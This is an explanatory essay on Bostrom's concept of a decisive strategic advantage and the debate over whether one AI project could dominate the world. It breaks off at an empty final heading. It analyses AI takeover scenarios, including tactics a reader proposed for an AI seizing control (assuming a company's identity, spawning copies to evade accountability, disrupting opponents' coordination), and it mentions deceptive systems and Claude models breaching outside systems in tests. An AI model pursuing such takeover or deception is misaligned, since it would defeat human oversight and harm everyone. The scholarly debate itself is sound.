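# Decisive strategic advantage: Bostrom's concept and its critics

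## Bostrom's argument, 2005 to 2014

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and directed it until it closed in 2024, gave the idea its standard treatment in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014). He asked whether a single AI project might get far enough ahead of its rivals to dictate the future, or whether many projects would advance together with none of them in command. AI safety researchers, rationalists and effective altruists have disputed his answer ever since, disagreeing about how large a lead a project would need, how long it could keep one, and whether a group with the power to dominate the world would use it.

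Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, and it is fast or slow depending on how much calendar time it takes. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom distinguishes the singleton from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a power that a project could use to build a singleton, though it might never try to.

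### The singleton

Bostrom (2005) worked out the idea of a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*, nine years before the book. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and defined a singleton by two powers held by the agency at the top. The agency can ward off every internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

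A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. Less obviously, a moral code that everybody follows because everybody else enforces it would also qualify, as would a set of cultures that had all come to hold the same values. Bostrom also imagines an unobtrusive singleton, a machine that guarantees security in the background and that the inhabitants hardly notice. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

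All of these share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which parties acting separately bring about a result that is bad for all of them. Bostrom's examples are arms races, a scramble to colonize space that uses up the resources everyone wanted, and evolutionary competition that leads to a dystopia. He adds the case of a state, an elite or one person who gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or plunder everyone else. That winner might well form a singleton too, but Bostrom argues that one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

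The danger is that a singleton might be bad. When one state among many goes wrong, rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and its neighbors' success can inspire reform. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because it has no rivals or neighbors. With good enough surveillance and mind control, it might also last forever.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. The concept is so broad that a well-enforced treaty would fulfill this prediction as fully as a conquest would. One of his reasons was the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. This is weak support for so large a claim, since there is only one such history. He also noted that wider use of cryptography might work against some kinds of central control. His other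 reason was that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. He took up this possibility in the book.

### How a lead could become decisive

Bostrom's argument depends on how far the first project is ahead of the second, and he begins by comparing the length of this lead with the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. With a takeoff of moderate length, either outcome is possible. Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, but he did not rule out a slow one.

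To estimate roughly how long leads last, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The nearest follower lagged the leader by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile, and 60 for the missile with several independently targeted warheads. Such lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Lags used to be far longer (China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years), and Bostrom accepts that globalization and surveillance may shorten them further. But he expects some lag to remain, because one team will always happen to have better people or better luck.

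The six cases are a small sample from one rivalry, and half of them show gaps of under five months. They support the claim that a lead of months or a few years is ordinary, but they are not evidence that such a lead is decisive. The Soviet Union was four months ahead with the first satellite, and that lead did not allow it to dominate any other country.

For a lead of that size to be decisive, ability has to grow very quickly while the lead lasts. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Bostrom's own, shows how much depends on this. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart, and their ability doubles at a steady rate. With a time lead of L and a doubling time of D, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. If ability doubles every 12 months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the figure is 64. If it doubles every week,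 there are 26 doublings in the half-year, and the leader is about 67 million times as capable. The time lead is the same in all three cases. (Daniel Kokotajlo later built on this relation, arguing that when progress in general speeds up, a shorter lead will do.)

Bostrom had a reason to expect growth to speed up partway through the takeoff. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence I increases as a fraction:

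dI/dt = O / R

Here O is optimization power, roughly the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving it. At first people supply nearly all of the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so each gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster than exponential if recalcitrance falls as ability rises. In one of his examples, ability doubles every 18 months up to the crossover, after which the next doubling takes 7.5 months and a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months. He offers these figures only as illustrations, and concedes that nobody knows the real shape of the recalcitrance curve.

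A follower that has already begun its own takeoff may still be hopelessly behind. In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months from human level to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. The second project is six months behind the first. Their takeoffs overlap by six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12 and the follower reaches the crossover only in month 15. The follower is this far behind because the six-month lead is longer than the three-month final phase. If that phase took eight of the twelve months, the follower would reach the crossover in month 10, before the leader finished, and the outcome would be much less clear.

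If two projects follow the accelerating curve described above six months apart, the leader is about 1.26 times as capable as the follower when the leader reaches the crossover (this calculation is also not Bostrom's). When the leader has grown a thousandfold from there, the follower is at less than four times the crossover level, and the leader is roughly 260 times as capable.

All of this assumes that the follower cannot simply copy the leader. Bostrom grants that diffusion, the spread of a technology through sale, publication, leaks or theft, works against any frontrunner. He compares the leader to a racing cyclist who takes the full force of the wind and shelters the riders behind. But a rider who drops too far back loses that shelter, and a project that lags badly may be unable to absorb the leader's discoveries. The leader might also stop its leaks or sabotage its rivals. If the frontrunner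 is an AI system, its parts need not have interests of their own, and it has no unhappy employees for a competitor to bribe or hire away.

Bostrom adds that even a rival that watched the leader closely might need many months to switch to the better approach. A reader called Larks questioned this step in *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a discussion of the chapter on the web forum LessWrong, saying that a government that could see the leader's code could just run it. Daniel Filan replied some years later that the code might not suit the rival's computers, and that the rival might be slow to accept that its own method had lost. Neither reason implies a delay of any particular length. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected more broadly that new technologies normally spread through the world before a small group can use them to dominate.

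The argument still has to show that a far more capable system would be able to dominate. Ratios like 64 or 260 cannot show this, because no one knows how much advantage such a multiple of ability would give in a conflict. Bostrom similarly remarks that if we were told an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. He therefore turns to particular tasks, including strategic planning, persuasion, hacking, and research into new weapons and other technology. He argues that a full superintelligence would greatly excel at all of them, so whoever controlled the first one would probably have a decisive strategic advantage. He adds that the system might not stay under control, in which case the advantage would belong to the machine rather than its builders.

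### Who would control the winning project

The number of people who build a system can be very different from the number who decide what it is for. The Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. They did not decide how to use the bomb. The scientists and engineers answered to the US military, which answered to the government, which answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults.

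In 2014 Bostrom could not say how large a successful AI project would be. It might need a huge research program, but if the design rested on a few basic principles, and most of the earlier work was public, a small team or even a lone hacker might finish the job. That last possibility has since lost much of its force. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, himself describes leading AI companies whose need for capital is climbing into the hundreds of billions of dollars. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at about the human level.)

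A government that thought a project on its territory was close to takeoff would probably want to nationalize it for national security reasons. It might try to acquire a foreign project by espionage, bribery, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy one that it could not acquire. Seizing a project changes who holds the lead but does not necessarily shorten it. Theft does shorten the lead, because the original owner still has what the thief took.

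But the government has to notice the project first. Watching the few best-funded projects is fairly easy, but finding a small one designed to be secret is much harder. Bostrom thought in 2014 that AI research required only a personal computer, and that an ordinary software business could serve as a front. Only skilled people reading the code could tell what it was for, and no agency has enough of them to read everything. Capable researchers do leave traces such as papers, degrees and conference talks, so an agency would have some chance of finding the project. Officials might still refuse to believe what they found. Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt remained skeptical even after the project had reached its full size.

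### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom draws a loose analogy with the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. During those years, and for some time afterward, the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one, but it did not make itself ruler of the world.

The United States could have tried this in two ways. One was to build up its arsenal and threaten or carry out a first strike against the industry of any country that started a nuclear program. Bertrand Russell, the philosopher, and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, both favored this hard line at the time. The other was to trade the monopoly for a strong international government. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, was a version of this second approach. An agency under the United Nations would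 have taken control of uranium and thorium mining and of nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear weapons matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, so he rejected the plan, and the arms race followed.

How much this history proves depends on whether the American advantage was ever decisive. In the discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, a reader called Lumifer doubted that it was, arguing that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. If Lumifer was right, the United States held back partly because it lacked the means, and the case offers little guidance on how the holder of a decisive advantage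 would behave.

Bostrom asks whether the things that restrain human groups would also restrain an AI. People and states gain less from each additional unit of resources, so hardly anyone would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it. An AI's goals might not have diminishing returns, and then a risky bid for the whole world could be worth making. People also obey rules that forbid certain acts whatever the payoff, or stop when they have enough, and an AI might do neither. Human plotters fear consequences they cannot foresee, with good reason, since even successful revolutions often fail to bring what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might foresee the consequences more clearly.

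Bostrom also argues that the risk of betrayal discourages people from conspiring to seize power. If a hundred people could seize power together, sixty of them could then shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the last fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to uphold the existing rules from the start. An AI that is a single unified agent has no factions, so it does not face this risk.

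Finally, world conquest by nuclear war would have done almost unthinkable harm, even during the American monopoly. A country would be far more tempted if it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or win over foreign populations by persuasion alone. If the aim were a fair and representative world government, Bostrom is not sure there would be a convincing moral objection.

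Bostrom concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely than past powers to form a singleton. Some of his reasons apply more widely than others. His points about appetite and rules show only that an AI *could* lack human inhibitions. Whether a particular AI lacks them depends on the goals it ends up with. His point about factions applies to a single agent but not to a large collection of systems with different aims. The prospect of an easy victory would also tempt a human government that controlled an obedient AI, although that government would still have rival factions.

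### Later statements

In recent papers Bostrom has written more about how a lead affects safety than about how it could enable conquest. In 2025 he proposed that companies whose shares people all over the world can buy should develop AGI, under government regulation. He still thinks a large enough economic gap between countries would probably lead to a military gap. But he also values a lead because it can give the frontrunner time to stop at a dangerous level of capability and test its safeguards, which it can do only if no less careful rival is close behind. He takes no side on whether one AGI company would be better than several, but he argues against a nationalized American "Manhattan project", partly because it could more easily end in an extreme concentration of power. In an August 2025 preamble for LessWrong, he called his model "basically the status quo" and said he did not have very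 high conviction in it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered when to launch superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best course was to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. This again requires that competitors leave enough time for a pause. He acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no single launch, only a continuous and distributed process of advances and deployments. Continuity alone would not refute the 2014 argument, because in the example with the six-month lead, both projects improve without any sudden jump and the gap still opens.

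## Objections to a sudden lead, 2014 to 2020

Paul Christiano set out his objection in October 2014, in a guest section of KatjaGrace's reading-group discussion. He wrote that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or alliance, rather than giving small groups power over everyone else. A group with a new technology usually sells or leases it, because the technology is more useful when more people use it. In a war the group would also have to worry about arming its enemy, but Christiano expected allies to keep sharing until at most a handful of factions were left.

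A group that refused to share would be doing its research alone while the much larger rest of the world did its own. The group would fall behind unless its technology was good enough to make up for the difference in size. So anyone who expects AI to give one project a decisive strategic advantage has to explain why AI is unusual. Christiano took Bostrom's main explanation to be that AI might bring an abrupt rise in productivity, and he estimated how big the rise would have to be.

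### The size of the jump

Christiano's estimate for a team with a budget of $1 billion was something like a 10,000-fold rise in output. That would bring the team's output to $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2014, which he described as still a modest fraction. A thousandfold rise would bring it to $1 trillion, less than the roughly $1.8 trillion the world spent on its armed forces that year. He thought a 10,000-fold jump was conceivable but unlikely.

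The gain a company would need depends on its budget, and AI budgets have grown enormously since then, as Bostrom's 2025 description of the leading companies shows. A company that spent, say, $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion. The world economy has grown too, so reaching an eighth of it would now take a gain closer to 150-fold. A 27-fold gain would match the world's military spending in 2024, which was about $2.7 trillion.

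Spending a hundred times as much only halves the pace of growth that the leader needs. Suppose that productivity rises in proportion to ability, that the first project leads by six months, and that the rest of the world has whatever the second project has. By the formula given earlier, 2^(L/D), a 10,000-fold advantage requires ability to double about every two weeks. The extra spending reduces the required advantage to a hundredfold, but that still requires a doubling about every four weeks, which is extremely fast.

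Christiano's calculation compares one team with the whole world economy, but a company that can raise $100 billion may face a more immediate obstacle in rivals that have raised similar sums. Such a company is also no longer a small group, since it has investors, customers and a government that takes an interest in it.

### Armies, theft and surprise

A reader called diegocaleiro thought that Christiano had set too strict a standard. A project that could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere would not have to outproduce the world. It could also steal, and if it stole faster than the world economy grew, it would eventually own most of what everyone else had made.

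Christiano answered that armies are expensive too, which is why the thousandfold figure matters, and that stealing works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought AI looked more suited to productive work than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. In his view, a firm that dominated the economy would more probably have its assets seized by force than succeed in seizing other people's.

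In a reply, diegocaleiro argued that an AI might take over a company's name, signature and bank account, and so in effect become the company. It might also make altered copies of itself, so that nobody could hold the original responsible for what the copies did. And it might break up its opponents' ability to work together, as the Italian mafia did with the police. These tactics depend more on skill at deception than on output, and comparing budgets does not measure that skill. But diegocaleiro gave no reason to think that an AI would have this skill before its targets had AI systems of their own to defend them.

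Christiano conceded that in the world of 2014, a sophisticated enough AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict because nobody was prepared for one. He would be surprised if that were still true once human-level AI looked plausible. He also agreed with Bostrom that there were reasons to think a project would gain a decisive strategic advantage if AI improved very quickly, especially if few people saw it coming.

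He described another route, in which the value of what people already own changes abruptly. If AI research grew from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. Its assets would have to rise about 90,000-fold in value relative to everything else. Investors who foresaw this would buy in early and spread the gains, so this route also depends on surprise.

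### One design in many hands

Katja Grace pointed out in her notes on the chapter that an AI system could be far more capable than all of humanity and still not give anyone a decisive strategic advantage. Copies of the system might belong to different people who want different things, as usually happens with successful technologies. For example, the company that built it might sell versions adapted to each customer's goals. The AI would then in a sense have taken over the world, but its copies would be working for much of society and would not act together.

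Whether a company sells its AI or hoards it therefore matters, but Grace doubted that this would be much of a choice, because she expected one option to be obviously better in the circumstances. Her example was writing. A lone inventor might have seen it as a good basis for a private bid for power, since it speeds up so much else, but would have done badly by keeping it secret. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because writing is of little use to someone with no one to write to, whereas a company can put a million copies of its own system to work without selling any.

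Grace also questioned how much of a gap could open before Bostrom's crossover point. Until then, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A lead that depends on self-improvement would therefore have to develop almost entirely after the crossover.

A gap might instead come from a single insight that nobody else has. The economist Robin Hanson had argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, in the Foom debate ("foom" is slang for a sudden, local explosion in AI ability). Grace quoted Hanson as saying that in most big systems the overall architecture matters much less than getting a lot of details right, and that in his nine years as an AI researcher he had never seen a choice of architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

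Hanson had left the field about twenty years earlier, and at least one architecture has made a huge difference since then. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Because they published it, every competitor could use it, and Google did not gain lasting dominance. This counts against Hanson on the importance of architecture and in favor of Christiano on diffusion. A company that made a similar discovery today might keep it secret.

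### How often technologies jump

Grace and Christiano also helped to found AI Impacts, a research project that studied how unusual a sudden jump would be. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. By this measure, chess programs jumped ahead by a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare. The researchers had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, though they had not finished looking.

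The list of five cases leaves out the moment when something first exists, because going from no scooters to one is an infinite jump by this measure and is uninformative. The list also doesn't give a rate, which would require counting the technologies that did not jump. In a comment on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a reader who had looked at a sample of 50 technologies reported big discontinuities in well over 5% of them. The reader's examples included the Bessemer process for making steel and the printing press, though a later note marked the printing press as probably wrong. The two inquiries may have defined "big" differently, so the real frequency is unsettled.

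AI Impacts also examined reasons why AI might be an exception. One is that humans achieve vastly more than other apes although little evolutionary time separates them, so a small improvement in intelligence might have enormous effects. The researchers replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at, such as physics, and that much of human success may come from language and shared knowledge, not individual brainpower. Another reason is that a developer with one advanced system can quickly run a great many copies. But all software can be copied quickly, and copying only magnifies a jump that has already happened. A new audio player can go onto millions of machines overnight without causing a great jump, because those machines already have a slightly worse one.

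The feedback loop in which AI improves AI is harder to dismiss. Each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so the process might look like a discontinuity to the people living through it even if it contained none. AI Impacts answered that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast enough or long enough to dominate the world. It found none of the arguments for a jump convincing but called the question open.

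They also wrote that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. This seems too strong, because one project can get far ahead of another on the same smooth curve if the curve is steep. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates continuity from speed for the same reason, counting progress without sudden jumps as continuous however little time it takes. Christiano expected continuous progress, with AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year arriving years, not months, before AI that could make it grow by 100%. Those years would make it hard for one project to get far ahead of the rest.

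### Garfinkel's two claims

Ben Garfinkel worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and became the best-known critic of the argument in *Superintelligence*. He questioned the fear that AI would cause a catastrophe by accident. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel 2018), a talk to effective altruists in London, described the standard story, in which a single AI system makes a massive jump and becomes far more capable than any other system or any human. Its designers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a way they never intended and cannot stop. Garfinkel said less about strategic advantage itself, but the story begins with the same jump that would put one project far ahead. He referred his listeners to Grace and Christiano on whether to expect that jump, so his doubts in 2018 were not independent of theirs.

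Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two claims that people tend to discuss as one. The term "hard takeoff" can refer to either. The first is sudden emergence, which the *Sudden emergence* page of Issa Rice's wiki defines as a jump to extremely capable AI systems after a long series of mostly inconsequential ones. The second is an explosive aftermath, in which AI ability increases rapidly once human-level AI exists.

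Human-level AI could emerge suddenly without then improving explosively, and vice versa. If it emerged suddenly and then improved slowly, the first project would have a human-level system while its rivals had almost nothing, and would keep that advantage until they caught up. If AI emerged gradually and then exploded, several projects would be close together at the start, and the outcome would depend on how long the leader's head start was compared with the explosion. Bostrom's argument is mainly about the second situation, since he defines the takeoff as starting from roughly human ability. Showing that human-level AI will arrive gradually therefore does not refute him, but it does mean that everyone else will have fairly good AI when the explosion starts, which makes them harder to dominate.

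In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel called the picture behind sudden emergence a "brain in a box". In this picture, the world has only narrow AI systems with limited effects until one day somebody has a machine that can do more or less everything a human mind can. He offered two alternatives. AI systems might gradually become more general and more capable, with no particular day on which human-level AI arrives. Or the most useful systems might stay specialized, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, with many of them together doing what people had expected of one general mind. Specialization often has advantages, and Garfinkel suggested that the best level of generality might not be very high.

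Garfinkel came closest to discussing strategic advantage on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he answered questions about the interview in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. A reader suggested that one general system controlling many narrow ones would be far more powerful than human managers controlling the same tools, and asked whether a lead of a few months would then be enough. Garfinkel replied that the management of AI systems would itself be automated gradually. The smoother progress is, he wrote, the harder it is to tell a story in which one group gets far ahead of the others. He was unsure how "unsmooth" progress would have to be for that to happen, and he did not say whether a few months would be enough.

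Garfinkel accepted that a large enough jump in AI progress would matter. During the spread of farming, no community could steer the course of history because none could control the others. If farming gave an edge, some group would adopt it, and the others would have to follow or lose influence, even though people often preferred to hunt and gather. Garfinkel thought AI might be different if progress were highly discontinuous and centralized, since one political community could then become much more powerful than all the others.

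### What gradual progress would change

Gradual progress helps prevent accidents mainly by giving developers practice. Garfinkel imagined countless training runs over several years, producing many kinds of systems for many uses. Developers would have many chances to notice that a method was going wrong. Someone who trained a cleaning robot only to minimize dust would see the mistake before the robot could turn a door knob. If a training method tended to produce deceptive systems, he expected people to catch some clumsy or harmless deceptions first. Developers could also use existing AI systems to help make the next ones safe.

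Having many powerful systems, none with a decisive strategic advantage, is not much protection by itself. If most of them were willing to harm people, Garfinkel would not count on them to hold each other back, just as no one should count on wars between humans to save endangered gorillas.

He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century at 0.1% to 1%, and had said in the interview that his estimate had fallen about tenfold. He still considered this more than enough to justify a lot of work. In 2018 he had estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind, and he ranked both fields well above most other causes.

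Garfinkel treated conflict between great powers as a separate danger that does not require a sudden jump. AI might change which countries are strongest, make attack easier than defense, or lead governments to misread each other while the technology is changing quickly. He found these worries plausible but thought too few people had studied them for anyone to know how serious they were. A war could also be terrible without affecting the distant future. He was more doubtful about lock-in, the idea that early decisions about AI might permanently shape the world, because he could find few human choices, apart from the major religions, that had lasted even for centuries.

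Later he wrote that the more gradual progress is, the more important instability becomes relative to accidents. Instability may also be harder to fix. Enough researchers working hard enough might solve a technical safety problem, but preventing some of the outcomes of instability might take international institutions far stronger than any that have existed. If this is right, his criticism shifts attention from runaway AI to rivalry between states, the subject of much of the later argument about decisive strategic advantage.

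### Replies to Garfinkel

The AISafety.com Reading Group, which discusses papers on AI risk, spent two sessions on the interview. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticized do not appear in *Superintelligence* or the Foom debate. The objection is somewhat persuasive about the jump, because Bostrom considered takeoffs of moderate length and worked through a case in which two projects overlap for months, and neither closely resembles the "brain in a box" scenario. Howie Lempel, who conducted the interview, replied that Garfinkel had written out some of his arguments more fully elsewhere.

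More fundamentally, the group questioned Garfinkel's answer when Lempel asked him to suppose that narrow systems were very good at programming AI. Garfinkel had replied broadly about doing science. Science involves many different tasks, so it is reasonable to expect machines to take them over one at a time, but programming AI is a much narrower job. If machines mastered it early, the feedback loop could start while they were still poor at most other things, and progress could speed up sharply without a general mind. Lempel agreed that it would have been useful to press Garfinkel on this.

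In a comment below Garfinkel's answers, a reader called Sammy wrote that the older arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally, turning "progress will become very fast" into "one machine will suddenly leap ahead". Garfinkel agreed that some of the general principles were correct, but did not think this was enough to support the conclusion. Economists have not settled whether growth will ever become much faster. Hanson and Yudkowsky both assumed that it would, but disagreed about how sudden, extreme and local the change would be, and a lead for one project depends on those features.

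The "brain in a box" scenario still has defenders. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that some future kind of AI, unlike today's language models, will go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. A small team could do that much work before anyone else noticed. The essay expects this sudden emergence to produce a very sharp, local takeoff and give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, even without an explosive aftermath in which the AI improves itself. It concedes that such breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies with a lot of money to be made, and its examples of good ideas that came surprisingly late include wheels on suitcases. The argument is coherent, and Christiano's objection would fail if it were right, but it rests on a guess about a kind of AI that nobody has built.

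### How the expectations have held up

By the end of 2026, events had fit the gradual picture of emergence well. Several companies had been selling steadily better AI systems to the public for years, and human-level AI had not arrived on any single day. Smaller failures also came first, as Garfinkel had expected. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported on four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. People noticed these failures and the company made them public, but Garfinkel's optimism also requires developers to learn from such warnings in time, and the incidents cannot show whether they will.

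The suggestion that specialized systems might win out over general ones has held up less well. The leading models are highly general, and the same one may write software, prove theorems and help to design proteins. If systems were specialized, a country could be behind in hacking but ahead in weapons design, and no single project would be first in everything. A project with the best general system may be ahead in all of these fields at once, which would make its overall lead larger.

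## Whether a small lead is enough, 2018 to 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at AI Impacts who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, accepted Christiano's view that change would be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He called this a soft takeoff, in which progress is continuous and spread over many projects. He argued that a single project or AI might still be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and he put the chance of this at 30% or more.

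He was estimating the chance that someone would have this power, and he did not expect a human group to use it. He worried that the leading project might fail to give its AI the intended goals, and that the AI would then take over. A project that succeeded might choose not to take over and, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects.

### Thirty years at a faster pace

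Kokotajlo began with military history, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a squadron of fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. To express such advantages, he borrowed Elo ratings from chess, in which a player with 400 points more than an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the world of 1910.

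If a 30-year lead was enough at that pace, a 3-year lead should be enough when progress is 10 times faster, and a 0.3-year lead when it is 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought leads of this length were common. Five of the six Cold War lags Bostrom listed were at least 0.3 years.

The historical claim is weaker than the arithmetic. One reader objected that Germany in 1939 depended on foreign supplies, and that industry in 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel to keep German tanks moving. Kokotajlo granted that this might be right. The reader also mentioned Afghanistan, where the United States lost politically despite a technological lead of roughly 30 years.

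Another reader pointed out that the 30-year figure applies to large countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year makes up about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double in size about seventeen times to match it.

### How a company might keep its lead

Christiano had argued in 2014 that a group that hoarded its technology would fall behind the much larger world outside. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish each one or keep it private. A project can use its own private discoveries and everything published. The project with the largest private hoard therefore has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world discovers more in total. If it also works slightly faster than the second project, the gap between them grows, and it grows faster still if discoveries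 speed up further research.

For a small lead to be enough, the leader has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research became 10 to 100 times faster, because companies would still employ human beings and use much the same computer networks. A project might then go three years without a serious leak. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but keeping secrets is much harder for a whole economy than for one company.

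The leader also has to pay its bills without selling its discoveries. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year, so Kokotajlo thought a leading project could survive on outside money for about five years. Christiano and other readers doubted this, because in an economy growing so quickly, the backers of a secretive project would soon be poor compared with investors in companies that sold their technology. Kokotajlo accepted the point and suggested that a government could tax the whole AI industry to pay for a secret project. A company might also sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine.

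Kokotajlo did not expect rivals to unite easily against the leader. He thought AI research depended on a few talented people talking face to face, and so was harder to share than goods are to trade. If a coalition did form, he wrote, it would be just another project that might gain the advantage. But a coalition of most of the world's AI companies would be a very different winner from a single firm. The claim about talent is also weaker now that AI research takes so much capital.

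In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the first is a year ahead of the second. Leaks and sales cut this lead to six months partway through the takeoff. Kokotajlo equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times that pace they come to only 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

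### The mistake

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious error, which none of his critics had noticed. He had confused an idea lead, which is the number of useful discoveries that the first project has and the second lacks, with a time lead, which is how long the second project needs to reach the first's current position. He explained the error in January 2021 in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) and recommended leaving the original essay out of LessWrong's collection of the best posts of 2019.

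Invented numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose that each project gains 100 ideas a year, and that domination takes a 30-year lead, or 3,000 ideas. The leader has a hoard of 300 ideas that nobody else has, so it is 3 years ahead. Then everyone starts working ten times faster. Finding 3,000 ideas now takes only 3 years, so a 3-year lead would be enough, as Kokotajlo had said. But the leader is now only 0.3 years ahead, because its rivals can find 300 ideas in that time. To dominate, it still needs a hoard of 3,000 ideas, ten times as many as it has.

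The leader's advantage in ideas can grow when discovery speeds up if every project relies on its own discoveries. The leader reaches the faster pace 3 years before the follower. During those years it finds 1,000 ideas a year while the follower finds 100, so its lead grows by 2,700 ideas to 3,000. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that speed up one after the other as they join a highway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at full speed.

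Now suppose that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public work, so everyone speeds up together. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, but only 100 are its own, and a follower that discovers nothing still gains the other 900. After three years the leader has 600 private ideas, which the follower could match in about eight months. At that rate, the leader's private ideas would take 27 years to reach 3,000. In the car analogy, a strong wind is pushing both cars and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration.

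The earlier formula, 2^(L/D), has the same limitation. It holds the time lead L fixed as the doubling time D shortens, which is correct for two projects that follow the same path independently. But when public research advances both projects, L shrinks too.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. A known frontrunner attracts talent and investment, and big companies often lobby for rules that hold back their competitors, but these effects would have to be very strong to preserve the lead. When a reader said that the essay's main claim survived, Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff could still produce a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because the more widely progress is spread, the harder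 it is for anyone to stay far enough ahead.

### What is left of the argument

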